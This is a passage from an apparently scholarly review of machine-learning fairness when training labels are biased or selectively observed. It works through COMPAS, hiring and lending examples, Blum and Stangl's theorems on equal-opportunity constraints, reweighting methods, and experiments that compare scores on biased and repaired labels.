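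Even if nobody knows which labels are wrong, we can calculate how far off a rate could be. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, do this for COMPAS, where the label records whether someone was arrested, not whether they committed an offence. They assume that every recorded reoffender really reoffended, but that some white defendants with no recorded reoffence did too. For simplicity, they treat the records for Black defendants as complete, so the hidden offences represent any under-recording among white defendants beyond that among Black defendants.

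Let α be the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders. If COMPAS rated all of them low-risk, the true false negative rate takes its highest possible value, and if it rated them all higher-risk, the lowest. The same two extremes give limits for the other rates. Setting α to 0.12 raises the reoffending rate for white defendants to 51%, the rate recorded for Black defendants. ProPublica's counts then give roughly these limits:

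| | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, possible true values | White defendants, if errors ignore features | Black defendants, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% to 29% | 16% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37% to 60% | 48% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59% to 94% | 77% | 63% |

Neither error rate for white defendants can reach the recorded rate for Black defendants, so equal rates of offending would not have removed the disparity that ProPublica reported. Fogliato and colleagues find that for most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders, the true disparities would be larger than the recorded ones. The difference in false negative rates would narrow only if COMPAS were better at identifying hidden reoffenders than recorded ones, which they consider unlikely. Their result seriously weakens the view that the unequal error rates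 merely reflect unequal base rates.

The evidence for calibration is even more fragile. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration on the recorded labels, but 20 hidden reoffenders among the white defendants would be enough to reverse that result if they all had a score of 8. Even if at most about a tenth of reoffenders could be hidden at any one score, 30 would be enough. Hidden reoffenders can also make a calibrated score appear miscalibrated. The risk score that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders, but it would pass the test if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped notice, in the right pattern across the scores.

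These limits are worst cases, and more assumptions narrow them considerably. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, repeated the analysis with software that finds such limits automatically. When they assumed that the errors do not depend on people's features, the false negative rate was no longer uncertain, which agrees with the table of criteria above. But they warn that an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence, and recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first.

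Fawkes and colleagues also applied the method to 14 standard fairness datasets. They judged that 69% of the datasets use a questionable proxy for the outcome of interest and 85% have selection bias. They trained three kinds of classifier to meet various criteria and computed the largest violation that a given amount of bias could hide. On average, independence was the most robust criterion and predictive parity the least. For a classifier trained to satisfy separation on the Adult income data, at most 5% wrong labels together with 5% missing people allowed the largest violation possible. With that much bias, an auditor would learn nothing from the measured value without further assumptions about the errors.

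Correct labels can also mislead if the organisation that uses them influenced the outcome. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that sets interest rates with an older model. If the bank charges one group higher rates as a result, more people in that group will default. The bank's pricing will then have created a base-rate gap that seems to justify rejecting applicants from that group.

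### When only accepted people have outcomes

A lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan, and a university sees grades only from the students it admits. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It differs from the selection model above because the earlier decisions depend on people's features and not directly on the label, which was not yet known (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022, *Don't Throw It Away!*).

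Among accepted people with the same features, the share of positives is correct, provided the features include everything the decision-maker used. But accepted people tend to have better features than rejected ones, so the positives among them are not a random sample of all positives. This makes TPR and FPR unreliable, although selection by group and label did not change them. The data contain no outcomes for people whose features always led to rejection.

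Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, describe an extreme case in which an employer checks its own decisions for equal opportunity using only the people it hired. The measured gap between groups is then always zero. Even if the employer hired 80% of the good workers in group a and 20% of those in group b, every good worker in its records is someone it hired, so the measured TPR is 100% in both groups.

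An employer can predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions will affect the fairness measurement. Suppose group b has 500 good workers among 1,000 applicants, and the employer hires 300 of them, a TPR of 0.60. A model then predicts that 100 of the rejected applicants would have done well, when the true number is 200. The employer now counts 400 good workers and reports a TPR of 300/400, or 0.75, so underestimating the rejected applicants makes it appear fairer to them than it was.

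Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general formula. Let e be the average error of the predictions for rejected people (predicted minus true share of positives), v the rejection rate, and m the share of positives after filling in the predictions. Then

measured TPR = TPR · (1 − v · e / m).

In the example, v is 0.6, e is −1/6 and m is 0.4, so the measured TPR is 1.25 times the true one. A decision-maker can't compute e directly because it concerns people whose outcomes are unknown. One way to estimate it is to accept some people the policy would normally reject and give more weight to outcomes that had little chance of being observed.

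Independence avoids the problem because checking it requires no labels. But the measured selection rates depend on who applied. Fawkes and colleagues note that a firm with a reputation for rejecting women may receive few applications from them, so its hiring can look balanced even though its past decisions distorted the applicant pool. They argue that an auditor has to choose a reference population and defend that choice. At a minimum, the reference population should be the one in which the model will be used, not the one that supplied the training data.

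### Health costs and benefit fraud

Favier and colleagues illustrate label bias with a widely used US health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. Among patients the algorithm rated as equally at risk, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues traced this to the label, which used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

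Some patients with high needs had records that suggested low needs, and this happened more often to Black patients. The score therefore failed sufficiency when measured against the true label, because the same score corresponded to different levels of need in the two groups. An audit against costs could easily miss this, because a score can predict costs equally well for both groups while understating the needs of one. Detecting the problem required a separate measure of health.

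The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be an example of selection bias. The Dutch tax administration used a system to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit for fraud. The administration falsely accused thousands of parents and made them repay the money. The system treated people without Dutch nationality as a higher fraud risk, and the harm fell disproportionately on them.

The model's data came from a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, which relied heavily on tips from the public. Favier and colleagues think it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch citizens for the same offence. If foreigners who committed fraud were twice as likely to enter the data as Dutch citizens who did, and honest people in both groups entered at equal rates, the recorded odds of fraud would be twice as high for foreigners as for Dutch citizens with the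 same features and the same true risk. A false tip left on file as fraud would also be a wrong label, so the data may have had both kinds of bias.

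## When a fairness constraint undoes the bias in training data

A fairness constraint can never raise accuracy when the labels are correct, because it only removes classifiers the employer could choose. But if the labels are wrong, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors may be inaccurate in reality, and a constraint that rules it out can make decisions more accurate. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions, training on badly biased data with an equal opportunity constraint yields exactly the Bayes-optimal classifier for the unbiased distribution.

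### Strong and weak applicants

Blum and Stangl start from the best possible classifier on unbiased data. In the hiring example, strong applicants are the ones this classifier selects, and weak applicants are the ones it rejects. They assume that the same share of each group is strong and that the classifier is wrong about every applicant with the same probability η < 1/2. A share 1 − η of strong applicants would therefore do the job well, and so would a share η of weak ones. These assumptions make the true base rates equal, so the best classifier meets independence, separation and sufficiency on unbiased data. The features that mark someone as strong may differ between the groups, so the employer can't assume that a rule learned from group a also works for group b.

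Bias affects only group b, through missing people, a share ε₁ of positives recorded as negative, or both.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of them strong, and η is 0.1. Nobody drops out, but supervisors mislabel half of b's good workers:

| | Strong, group a | Weak, group a | Strong, group b | Weak, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positive | 450 | 50 | 225 | 25 |
| Recorded negative | 50 | 450 | 275 | 475 |

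Only 45% of the strong applicants in group b have a positive record, so a learning method that minimises errors against the recorded labels will reject everyone in the group. The next table compares that rule with three others.

| Rule | Recorded errors | True errors | Recorded TPR, a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the strong in both groups | 400 | 200 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Select the strong in a, reject all of b | 350 | 600 | 0.9, 0 |
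| Reject everyone | 750 | 1,000 | 0, 0 |
| Select everyone | 1,250 | 1,000 | 1, 1 |

Equal opportunity rules out the second row. An employer who rejects all of b must also reject all of a, which adds 400 recorded errors in a group whose records are correct. The best remaining choice is to select the strong applicants in both groups, which raises true accuracy from 70% to 90%. The employer doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong, or which ones.

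### Two ways recovery can fail

A fairness constraint can fail to recover the best classifier because that classifier violates the constraint on the biased data, or because another classifier meets the constraint with fewer errors on that data.

Equal opportunity avoids the first failure because neither missing people nor mislabelled positives change the measured TPR. It avoids the second by requiring the groups to have equal TPRs, if group a is large enough and its labels are not too noisy.

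Separation handles missing positives equally well, under the same conditions. It fails when labels are wrong, because wrong labels raise the measured FPR. In the worked case, selecting the strong applicants gives a recorded FPR of 0.10 in group a and 0.37 in group b, so the best classifier violates separation. The way to satisfy separation that loses the least accuracy is to keep b's decisions unchanged and make a's worse, by hiring 150 of a's weak applicants and rejecting about 17 of its strong ones. True accuracy is then 83%, which is higher than with no constraint but lower than the 90% achieved under equal opportunity.

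Independence has the opposite weakness. Blum and Stangl give an example without noise in which half of each group is positive, but half of b's positives are missing from the sample. The best classifier selects half of a's sample but only a third of b's, so independence excludes it. They report similar trouble with wrong labels, but this seems to be a mistake, because the best classifier in the worked case still selects 50% of each group.

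Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which an independence constraint recovers the best classifier. When wrong labels are the only bias, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. They claim that their theorem also covers missing positives, but this conflicts with Blum and Stangl's example, which satisfies the conditions even though the best classifier violates independence in the sample. The theorem is therefore reliable only if group b's positives and negatives go missing at the same rate.

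### The conditions for equal opportunity

Let β₁ and β₀ be the shares of b's positives and negatives that stay in the data, and π_a and π_b the groups' shares of the population. Blum and Stangl prove that equal opportunity recovers the best classifier if

π_a(1 − 2η) + π_b[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ε₁) − ηβ₀] > 0

π_a(1 − 2η) + π_b[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ε₁)] > 0.

The first inequality means that, across both groups combined, more strong applicants are recorded as positive than as negative. The second means the reverse for weak applicants. In the worked case the left sides are 0.35 and 0.85, so both inequalities hold.

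The proof narrows the choice to three classifiers:

1. Take any classifier that meets equal opportunity on the biased data. If it both rejects some strong applicants and selects some weak ones in a group, the employer can reduce both kinds of deviation together, keeping the TPR fixed and adding no recorded errors. Each group is then left with one kind of deviation at most.
2. Equal TPRs force that deviation to be the same kind and the same size in both groups.
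3. Recorded errors change in a straight line as the deviation grows, so the minimum lies at one end of the line. The candidates are to select exactly the strong, to reject everyone, or to select everyone.
4. The two inequalities state that the first candidate has fewer recorded errors than the second and the third.

Sharma and Deshpande prove that the conditions are also necessary. When the first condition fails, the constraint does harm, because the best classifier that meets the constraint on the records rejects everyone in both groups. In the worked case, this happens once supervisors mislabel more than 89% of b's good workers. Accuracy is then 50% with the constraint and 70% without it.

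The constraint also doesn't help when supervisors mislabel less than 44% of b's good workers, because most of b's strong applicants still have positive records and unconstrained training finds the best classifier by itself. It improves the outcome only when that share is between 44% and 89%.

Recovery is easiest when the disadvantaged group, b, is small, because most of the training labels then come from group a, whose labels are correct. If group b makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below 1/3, equal opportunity recovers the best classifier no matter how severe the bias is, as long as some correctly labelled positives remain.

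### Beyond two kinds of applicant

The proof by Sharma and Deshpande shows why recovery can be exact. As the previous section explained, training on biased data amounts to applying a threshold to the true probability r at the wrong level. In Blum and Stangl's model, r has only two values, here 0.1 and 0.9. Any threshold between them selects the same people, so the constraint only has to move b's threshold into that range.

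Real probabilities rarely leave such a gap. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both, and supervisors again mislabel half of b's good workers. The best threshold is 1/2, which gives an accuracy of 75%. Without a constraint, the employer keeps that threshold for group a but raises b's to 1. This rejects everyone in b and lowers accuracy to 62.5%. Equal opportunity requires the same threshold for both groups, so the employer sets it where the average recorded probability is 1/2. Someone with true probability r has a recorded probability of r in group a and r/2 in group b. The average is 3r/4, so the threshold is 2/3 and accuracy is about 72%. The constraint recovers most of the lost accuracy, but it makes the employer too strict with both groups.

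One of Sharma and Deshpande's extensions of the theorem allows the error probability to vary from person to person, up to some maximum below 1/2. If the base rates are equal and the best classifier still meets equal opportunity on unbiased data, the two inequalities are sufficient with that maximum in place of η.

For arbitrary distributions, letting the classifier abstain creates an artificial gap. If abstaining carries a loss of δ and a mistake a loss of 1, the best policy is to select people with r of at least 1 − δ, reject those with r of at most δ, and pass the rest to a human. If this policy meets equal opportunity among the people it decides on, and the two inequalities hold with δ in place of η, then training on the biased data under equal opportunity gives the right decision for each of those people. A smaller δ makes the inequalities easier to satisfy but passes more people to a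 human.

Another version applies when engineers can use only a limited family of classifiers, such as linear ones. It requires that the best classifier in the family is fair and stays the best when everyone's probability changes slightly. Because the permitted change is small, so is the tolerance for bias. If b is a fifth of the population and the permitted change is 5%, b's positives and negatives must enter the data at rates within 5% of each other. With the same numbers and no missing data, the result still holds if supervisors mislabel up to a quarter of b's good workers.

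Bias can also accumulate, for example when each year's records pass through the same prejudiced process. Sharma and Deshpande model this as repeated rounds of the same distortion. In the case with strong and weak applicants, suppose each round mislabels a fifth of b's remaining positives. Unconstrained training would start rejecting all of b in the third round, while training under equal opportunity would not fail until the tenth.

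### How much data recovery takes

The theorems assume unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated Blum and Stangl's setting with finite samples. They gave each person three features, made group b a fifth of the population and set η to 0.4, so even the best classifier was right only 60% of the time. They then deleted some of b's positives, trained a seven-parameter logistic regression under a separation constraint, and measured how often its decisions on unbiased test data matched the best classifier's. The results are averages over 50 runs and all levels of deletion.

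| Training examples | Decisions that match the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 94% |
| 30,000 | 98% |

With 300 examples and 90% of b's positives deleted, the constrained model matched the best classifier for only about 64% of group b. Even with 3,000 examples, a model without the constraint did better when no more than 20% of b's positives were missing. The theory predicts this because, at this noise level, most of b's strong applicants keep positive labels until a third of b's positives are gone. Below that point, the constraint has nothing to correct and can only add estimation error. The constrained model probably needs so many examples partly because the labels are extremely noisy, and fewer might be enough with cleaner labels.

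Akpinar and colleagues also tried distortions the theorem doesn't cover. When they randomly deleted examples from all of group b, more than 90% of decisions for b were still correct at moderate levels of deletion, but only 69% were correct when 99% of the group was missing, because so little data on b remained. When they gave the two groups different rates of label noise, results for b worsened as the difference between the rates grew. This was expected, because the best classifier then violates separation on the training data.

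### When the true base rates differ

If strong applicants make up a share s of a group, the best classifier's TPR in that group is

(1 − η)s / [(1 − η)s + η(1 − s)].

The TPR rises with s, so if the groups have different shares of strong applicants, the best classifier fails equal opportunity even on unbiased data. The constraint then excludes that classifier, so it cannot be recovered exactly.

A modest difference in base rates can cause serious errors. In one simulation by Akpinar and colleagues, 80% of group a and 50% of group b were strong. Because of heavy noise, the true base rates were only 56% and 50%, but the best classifier's true positive rates were 0.86 and 0.60. The model trained under separation matched the best classifier for just 42% of group b. Since b was the smaller group, changing its decisions to satisfy the constraint reduced overall accuracy less than changing group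 a's.

A constraint that can't recover the best classifier may still improve on unconstrained training. Changing the worked case so that only 30% of group b is strong gives true base rates of 50% for a and 34% for b. If supervisors mislabel half of b's good workers, unconstrained training rejects all of b and reaches 78% accuracy. Equal opportunity restores the right decisions in b but rejects about 59 of a's 500 strong applicants to match b's lower TPR. Accuracy rises to 87.6%, 2.4 points below the best possible 90%. But if supervisors mislabel only 40%, unconstrained training already reaches 90%, and the same constraint lowers accuracy to 87.6%. Whether the constraint helps therefore depends on how often supervisors mislabel b's good workers, which the employer can't determine from the records.

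Liao and Naghizadeh study a lender whose two groups of applicants may have different true base rates. They compare each constraint's effects on biased data and on correct data. When the records understate the creditworthiness of group b, the thresholds for both groups rise. Under independence or equal opportunity, the lender then turns away good borrowers from both groups and earns less. If b's base rate is low enough, a small amount of bias shifts b's threshold more under independence than under equal opportunity.

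One experiment took the FICO credit scores as correct and then lowered the repayment probabilities of Black applicants. The lender lost ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it lent only above a repayment probability of 91%. Without a constraint, understating every Black applicant's probability by a tenth was therefore enough to exclude them all. Each of the constraints prevented this. Because a constraint links the lender's decisions for the two groups, errors in group b's records also affect its profits from group a, which gives it a reason to correct them.

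### When the constraint does not suit the bias

Requiring equal false positive rates had a different effect in the credit test. As the bias grew, the lender's profit under this constraint could rise, sometimes above the profit with no constraint. But the gap between the groups' actual false positive rates also grew, from less than 0.01 to about 0.04, and the constraint was profitable partly because it no longer kept those rates equal.

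Equal opportunity generally fails if the records instead favour group a by marking some of its negatives as positive, which distorts a's measured TPR. Liao and Naghizadeh introduced such errors into the Adult income data and trained a classifier for equal opportunity. Its TPR gap on the original labels grew by about half a percentage point for each percentage point of negatives relabelled. An employer with such records would report equal TPRs even though the true TPRs differed.

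Requiring independence can also fail to undo the bias when the features contain errors. In a simulation where the scores of qualified members of group b were too low, requiring equal false positive rates still worked, but requiring independence or equal opportunity did not.

Favier and colleagues approach the choice of constraint by asking what would hold in a fair world. One possibility is that the groups have equal base rates. The other, which they call "We're All Equal", is that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Base rates may then differ if the features do. Combining each assumption with each type of bias gives four cases:

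| Assumed fair world | Label bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Equalising selection rates moves the model towards the fair one | Equalising selection rates in the sample overshoots |
| Equal chances given the features | Leaving the group out of the features may work | Leaving the group out of the features may work |

In the first row, the results differ because selection bias gives even a fair model unequal selection rates in the sample, and label bias does not. An engineer can avoid the overshoot by measuring selection rates on data from a representative set of people, which doesn't need to be labeled.

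Even in the favourable case, many models have equal selection rates, so equal rates aren't enough to identify the fair one. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3 both select the two groups at equal rates. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of thresholds can be consistent with the same biased data, and that choosing among them requires outside information.

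The second row has a familiar weakness because other features may reveal the group. Suppose supervisors mislabel 40% of group b's good workers, and two kinds of applicant both have a true probability of 0.8 of being good workers. If 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second belong to group b, a model that never sees the group will learn a probability of 0.51 for the first kind and 0.77 for the second.

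In simulations with equal base rates, Favier and colleagues found that a method that pushes for equal selection rates during training performed best under label bias and poorly under selection bias, as the theory predicts.

### Correcting the data instead

An engineer who suspects a particular bias can try to reverse it before training instead of constraining the classifier, usually by giving some training examples more weight than others. In the worked case, group b has 250 recorded positives and 750 recorded negatives. Blum and Stangl would count each of b's positives three times, so that b's base rate in the weighted data matches a's. Positives then outweigh negatives by 675 to 275 among b's strong applicants, and negatives outweigh positives by 475 to 75 among its weak ones. With these weights, unconstrained training selects all the strong applicants and none of the weak ones.

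Reweighting can do better than a constraint when probabilities vary continuously. With r spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same threefold weight moves b's threshold to 1/2 and leaves a's unchanged, so accuracy returns to 75%. The weight corrects b's threshold exactly because the true base rate is one half. If the true base rate were 30% in both groups, the matching weight would be about 2.4 and would leave b's threshold at 0.58.

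Reweighting depends more on the type of bias than equal opportunity does. Blum and Stangl construct a case in which a quarter of group b is truly positive, supervisors mislabel half of those positives, and two thirds of the group's true negatives drop out of the data. The recorded base rate is still a quarter, so the weights change nothing. But half of b's strong applicants have negative records, and with slightly more bias the trained model would reject all of b's strong applicants. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier if the two inequalities hold.

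*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* generalises reweighting to several fairness criteria. Jiang and Nachum assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen criterion, and that a biased labeller stayed as close to them as possible while producing a certain amount of unfairness. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For independence, this implies that the bias multiplied the odds of a positive label by a constant in each group, as selection bias does. They prove that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of people.

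Their algorithm finds the weights by trial:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights.
2. Measure how far it violates the criterion.
3. If it selects too few people from a group, raise the weights of that group's positives and lower those of its negatives.
4. Retrain, and repeat.

To test the method against known labels, the researchers took a collection of handwritten digits and changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". They required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share. Accuracy on correct labels was 96.2% with reweighting, 94.1% with a constraint during training and 88.2% with neither. A classifier trained on the correct labels reached 97.9%. The test favoured the method because the researchers knew the right target. An employer who reweights towards equal base rates assumes that the true rates are equal, and the algorithm will produce equal selection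 rates whether or not they are.

Reweighting changes how much each person counts but not their features, and it doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, change the features as well. They call a distribution ideal if the best classifier on it meets the fairness criterion exactly for any relative weighting of false positives and false negatives, so requiring fairness doesn't reduce accuracy. For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution among each group's positives and negatives, this requires three things to match across groups: the distance between the positives' and negatives' averages relative to the spread, the ratio of their spreads, and the base rate.

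Their method searches for the ideal distribution closest to the data, again by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search is efficient if only group b's features may change. The method assumes equal base rates, so the engineer has to reweight the data first if they differ. If the divergence between the two distributions is D, the new classifier's error rates on the original and ideal data differ by at most √(2D), and its TPR gap on the original data is at most √(8D). For example, a divergence of 0.005 gives limits of 0.10 and 0.20.

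They also applied the method inside the language model Llama 2, which converted short biographies into numbers that a classifier used to predict each person's occupation. Shifting those numbers towards an ideal distribution reduced the TPR gap between men and women in every occupation, while accuracy was about the same as with other methods, at 77% to 79%. But the nearest ideal distribution isn't necessarily the true, unbiased one. The true distribution may be much further away if the bias was large, and it may not be ideal at all if the groups really differ.

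## Experiments that score models on biased and on unbiased labels

Most published measurements of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy use recorded labels. If those labels are biased, the measured change in accuracy from a fairness constraint can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. In the worked case with strong and weak applicants, the equal opportunity constraint raises true accuracy by 20 points but lowers accuracy on the recorded labels from 82.5% to 80%, so an experimenter who had only those labels would report a loss of 2.5 points.

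Checking whether this happens in practice requires two labels for each person, one for training and a better one for scoring. Few datasets contain both, so some researchers add errors to labels they assume to be correct. Others use cases where people judged someone whose real outcome is known, or field experiments where employers received equivalent applications.

### Errors added to known labels

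The idea of scoring fair models on both biased and unbiased labels comes largely from Wick, Panda and Tristan's *Unlocking Fairness* (2019). They objected that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then measure the models' accuracy against those same labels.

The researchers generated artificial people whose features and true labels did not depend on their group, so the true base rates were equal across groups. They also gave each person a second label that depended on the true label but was biased by group. In another test, they treated the reoffending records in COMPAS as the true labels and added biased ones. Because the base rates in COMPAS differ between groups, they also made a version of the test data by removing people until the rates matched.

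Three of the classifiers they trained aimed at independence:

- One added a penalty during training, equal to the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities.
- One gave some training examples more weight than others.
- One used the same penalty but computed it on extra people who had no labels.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the biased labels and another on the true ones. They measured fairness as the ratio of the groups' selection rates, and accuracy with the F1 score, which combines PPV and TPR.

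As in earlier research, the fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary one when scored on the biased labels. They were more accurate when scored on the true labels, and their advantage grew as the labels became more biased. On the COMPAS data with unequal base rates, fairness lowered accuracy even on the labels taken as true when little bias had been added, and raised it only once the added bias was large enough. The theorems on recovery predict this kind of crossover.

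Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their result can seem circular, since they assume that the true labels are fair and then find that fair classifiers match those labels better. But a classifier can be fair without being accurate, because random guessing also selects both groups at equal rates.

In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) added errors to seven real datasets to measure how much unfairness the errors cause in models trained without a fairness constraint. They changed 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data and left the test data unchanged. In a separate experiment, they removed the same percentages of the disadvantaged group from the training data. They repeated each run ten times. The table gives the average difference in TPR between the groups and a measure of how well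 the other features predict a person's group (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Dataset and groups | Unchanged | 20% of positives flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Whole group removed | Features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Adult income, marital status | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Violent crime rates, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
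| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Census employment, race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

Flipped labels did the most damage where the features revealed the group. A model can then learn that members of the disadvantaged group tend to have negative labels, and reject them while treating everyone else as before. On COMPAS and the employment data, where the model can't easily tell the groups apart, none of the changes was statistically significant. The flipped labels still did harm on the employment data, because they lowered the TPR of both groups. More good candidates were rejected in each group, but the gap between the groups stayed small. When Ceccon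 and colleagues removed the most revealing features one by one, flipped labels had less effect on the gap.

The test data is unbiased only in the sense that it is a random sample of the original dataset, so it still contains any prejudice in the original labels.

### Missing people

Removing people from the training data had much less effect than flipping labels. Even when the whole disadvantaged group was missing, the TPR gap grew significantly only between men and women in the Adult data and the chest X-rays. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers and regulators have overemphasised underrepresentation in training sets.

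The comparison is narrower than that conclusion suggests, because Ceccon and colleagues removed members of the group at random, regardless of label, which leaves the group's base rate unchanged. The remaining examples still have the right relation between features and label, and if that relation is similar in both groups, a model can learn it from the advantaged group alone. Selection that removes mainly one group's positives, however, changes the probabilities the model learns.

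Wick and colleagues tested that kind of selection. They kept label bias at 20% and made positives increasingly rare among the disadvantaged group in the training data but not the test data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the disadvantaged group. The reweighting method and the method with a penalty on the training data became unfair to the other group, and both lost accuracy.

Favier and colleagues predict this overshoot, and they developed their theory partly to explain these experiments. We can calculate its size in the earlier example, where 400 of group b's 700 good workers are missing from the data. A classifier that could identify every good worker but had to select 40% of each group in the data would select all 300 recorded good workers in group b and 100 of the 700 bad ones. In the full population, the same policy would select 800 of group b's 1,400 people, or 57%, compared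 with 40% of group a.

The classifier that computed its penalty on unlabelled people kept its selection rates almost equal however strong the selection bias became. It was also more accurate than the ordinary classifier on both the true and the biased labels. The apparent trade-off can therefore disappear even without better labels, if the people used for scoring are more representative than those used for training.

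This success depends on having unlabelled data free of selection bias. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called this requirement a critical limitation because it is not obvious how to collect such data. The reviewer also objected that all the experiments were synthetic. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the conference accepted the paper for its ideas, although the reviewers found the experimental validation lacking.

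### Human judgements with something better to compare

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested the idea on labels from real people in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods. One of its datasets, SchoolPerformance, covers 856 students. Lenders and Calders, who created the dataset, showed participants some facts about each student and asked whether the student would succeed. The data also record whether each student actually succeeded.

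Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks on the participants' predictions and applied fairness methods at several strengths, with sex and parents' education as sensitive attributes. They averaged the results over five random splits of the data. Fairer networks were less accurate when scored on held-out predictions by the participants, but more accurate when scored on the students' actual results.

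The ranking of the methods also reversed. Those with the best trade-off on the participants' predictions did worse on the actual results. Ordinary benchmarks could therefore lead an engineer to pick the method that corrects the least bias, because a method that reproduces more of the bias in the labels will score better on those labels.

The reversal was found in a dataset of only 856 students and needs confirmation on larger ones, but datasets with two sets of labels are rare. Defrance and colleagues note that the actual results may also contain bias, so they show what happens with better labels rather than perfect ones. The data also cannot separate prejudice from ignorance, because the participants saw only some of the facts about each student and may have made many mistakes unrelated to sex or parental education.

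In an audit study of hiring, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in a characteristic such as age. The applicants in each group are equally qualified by design, so a difference in callbacks (invitations to interview) is evidence of discrimination. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier audit study that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

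Sariola and colleagues trained classifiers to predict callbacks, as a firm might do to automate its hiring. They then tried a common remedy, which is to delete random older applicants without a callback from the training data until both groups have the same callback rate. To check the result, they also made a repaired set of labels:

1. Train a random forest to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group.
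2. For each applicant, compare the predicted chance of a callback as a younger person with the chance as an older person. The difference estimates how much being younger helps.
3. Remove the callback from the younger applicant whom youth helped most, and give one to an older applicant who had none.
4. Repeat until the two groups have equal callback rates.

They measured fairness as the younger group's FPR minus the older group's, so a positive number means that the classifier favours unqualified younger applicants over unqualified older ones. Every classifier selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. They also repeated the experiment on data in which they had roughly doubled the discrimination by deleting older applicants with callbacks. The random forest gave these differences:

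| Training data | Labels used for scoring | Original discrimination | Doubled discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised by deletion | Original | −0.031 | −0.038 |
| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 | 0.049 |

On the original labels, deletion appears to overcorrect slightly and favour older applicants, but on the repaired labels the same classifier still favours younger ones. Employers wrongly withheld callbacks from some older applicants, which inflates that group's measured FPR, as the formula for label flips predicts, and here hides discrimination against them.

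Sariola and colleagues report in their abstract that a disparity of about 10% remains. This figure comes from a neural network, whose difference on the repaired labels was 0.095. The random forest's difference was less than half as large. Later papers, including *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), repeat the 10% figure without mentioning that it depends on the model.

Selection bias made the discrepancy worse. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, a skill that the original study assigned independently of age. Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. After deletion equalised the callback rates, the neural network showed a difference of −0.11 on the original labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones.

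The discrimination in this data is real, but the repaired labels are estimates. The audit measures the gap in callback rates and gives good reason to expect equal rates without discrimination, but it doesn't show which applicants were discriminated against. The applicants are fictitious, so nobody knows how well they would have done the job. One step in the published procedure is also puzzling. It gives new callbacks to the older applicants estimated to gain least from being younger, although the stated aim is to find those whose age was decisive. If the code does the same, the repair may change the labels of the wrong older applicants.

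Training on repaired labels reduced the random forest's disparity by 60% compared with deletion, but lowered its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks applicants, by about one percentage point. The classifiers were weak, with an AUC of about 0.58 or 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, an audit of AI résumé screening, warns that a tool can look neutral because it is bad at the task.

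### Costs and gains with other causes

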